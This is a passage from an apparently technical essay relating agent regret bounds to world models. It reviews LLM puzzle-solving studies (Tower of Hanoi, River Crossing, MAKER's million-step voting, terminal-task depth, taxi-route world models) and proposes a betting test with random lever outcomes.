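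The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a later version. Those cases wouldn't have affected a regret bound. They replied to the second objection that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. An illegal move is a mistake regardless of how long the full answer would be.

They also rejected programs because they wanted to test reasoning and the standard solution is probably in the training data. The theorems don't distinguish between solving a puzzle by reasoning and solving it with a program, so a model that can write and run a program has a regret close to 0 on the Tower of Hanoi at any practical size.

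Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, the model began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length is evidently a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

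### Playing one move at a time

Unlike a model that writes out a full list of moves, an agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played the Tower of Hanoi through a tool that made one move at a time, showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. Both models started to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated what they had done there. Each result comes from a single run, and both models are now old.

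These loops produce a regret of 1 that has nothing to do with knowledge of the rules. A model stuck in a loop never finishes, although it may be able to predict the result of every move perfectly. A player who picked legal moves at random would have a regret of 0, because the theorem's *Eventually* goals have no deadline, though eight disks would take about 576,000 moves on average. In practice, a limit on the number of moves would make both fail.

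### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a complete solution with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns its move and the position that results.
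2. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

If a single answer is correct with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of solving a puzzle of s moves with a lead of k votes is

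(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the model would average about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99.9%.

The formula assumes that the correct answer is always the most likely one. If a model usually made the same mistake at some step, voting would select that mistake. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, one step still took 18 rounds of voting. A regret bound depends on steps like that, and a less regular environment may have more of them.

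The result shows that q doesn't put a fixed limit on what a model can do, because the software around the model can raise q almost as high as anyone likes. But that software relied on the researchers' knowledge of the puzzle, since they had divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy. A model that had to divide up a task itself could make mistakes in doing so, and voting on individual moves wouldn't correct them.

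The run also gives more direct, though modest, evidence of a world model than the theorem would. The system correctly predicted the position after each of more than a million consecutive moves. These positions are only 0.03% of the 3.5 billion that 20 disks allow, but the same rule applies in all of them. The prompt included the rule, so the model did not have to discover it, only apply it.

### Depth and number of turns

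An agent with a command line can often avoid long chains of decisions. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines the depth of a terminal task as the number of turns that have to happen one after another because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the last output. (This differs from the goal depth n.) They estimated depth by telling models how many turns they had and finding the smallest number that was enough. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% took no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent wrote all its commands at once and never looked at a result.

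The theorem's test goals would also be shallow in this sense. Fifty pushes of the sticking door have a goal depth of 101, but an agent that can write programs could press a button and then run a loop that returns to the door, pushes it and counts the openings. The loop would run reliably through all fifty pushes. Such an agent would have a q close to 1 for everything except the first decision, and its regret would come almost entirely from bad bets. The limits in the first table of this section therefore apply mainly to agents that must decide each step separately.

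Real software is less predictable, so Huang and colleagues also built 105 tasks that no single script can solve. Each task has several segments, and in every segment the usual approach fails for a reason the agent can discover only by running the commands, such as an odd default setting. None of six recent models passed half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed a segment with probability 0.88 and GLM-5.3-Flash with probability 0.74. At those rates, they would complete six segments in a row 47% and 16% of the time, respectively.

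If each segment counts as one sub-goal, a q of 0.88 gives a best guaranteed error of 0.44, and a q of 0.74 gives no useful guarantee. This way of counting is harsh because a segment contains many smaller steps, but both rates are still far below the 99.99% per step for GPT-5's sums. Language models are extremely reliable only on chains where somebody has already told them how the environment works.

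### What fixed rules leave untested

In the Tower of Hanoi and MD5, every action has one possible result, so a tester who knows this needs only one short either-or goal to test the agent's model of each transition. A million further moves show that the agent can follow rules for a long time, but add nothing to what the tester learns about its model. They don't show that the agent could distinguish a door that opens 70% of the time from one that opens 50% of the time.

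A long run of successes may also cover only a narrow set of situations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models gave valid directions nearly every time. When occasional detours forced them off their planned routes, the share of valid routes fell to about two-thirds in one test. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from a model's directions, and it contained streets that don't exist. In the theorem's terms, regret was low for ordinary trips and much higher for trips with a detour. A test without detours would not have shown the difference.

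These models were trained only on routes, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a current language model represents New York. But it shows why a tester should choose goals that take an agent away from its usual path. The either-or goals in Theorem 1 do this because they cover every action in every state, including actions that a sensible agent would rarely choose.

None of the language-model studies in this section used those goals. Lu and colleagues tested only simulated planners. Richens and colleagues did too, and they propose testing existing reinforcement-learning agents next.

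### A test with random outcomes

A direct test of a language-model agent would not be hard to build. It could use a simulated world of six rooms with three levers in each. Pulling a lever would move the agent to one of three rooms, with probabilities that the tester draws at random, for a total of 54 possible transitions. Every room must be reachable from every other. Rooms and levers should have meaningless names so that the agent's training data doesn't help.

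The agent must not receive the probabilities, because its bets would then only show that it had read them. It could instead get a record of 200 past pulls of each lever in each room, which is 3,600 lines of text. Even the best estimate from 200 pulls would typically be off by about 0.035 for a probability of 0.5.

For each transition, the tester offers ten bets on ten pulls, "at most k" against "more than k" for each k from 0 to 9. That makes 540 goals of depth 21. The agent has to bet before it touches a lever. In interactive game benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules while playing. A good score on such a benchmark shows that an agent can learn an environment, but the theorem is about what the agent already knows.

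When bets are on ten pulls, an agent can make the errors that a limited record causes and still keep its regret below 0.5. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent believes it is 0.6. It bets on "more than five", which succeeds 38% of the time, whereas "at most five" would succeed 62% of the time. Its regret is 0.39. An agent that reads the record carefully could therefore satisfy a bound of 0.5 on all 540 goals, and the direct calculation would limit the error of the recovered model to about 0.1.

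To check the bound, the tester would also let the agent pursue each goal to the end 20 times, for a total of 10,800 runs. The tester set the probabilities, so the best achievable success rates are known. The reference values for certifying single transitions by the method of Lu and colleagues are also known, although that method would need its own set of bets.

To see what the bets depend on, the tester could swap the order of the two options, since some models choose by position, and reword the question. The tester could also run agents without the record, which should do no better than chance, and agents with a record from a different world, which should bet according to that record and do badly in this one. If an agent's bets vary from run to run, the tester could take a majority vote over several answers, as MAKER does, and treat the vote as part of the policy.

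The tester would also have to decide whether the agent may run code on the record. With code, a current model would probably count the outcomes, write down a table of probabilities and calculate each bet. It would most likely pass, but that would be unsurprising, because the table is itself a world model. Without code, the agent would have to estimate the probabilities by reading the record, and the tester could judge the accuracy of those estimates from its bets.
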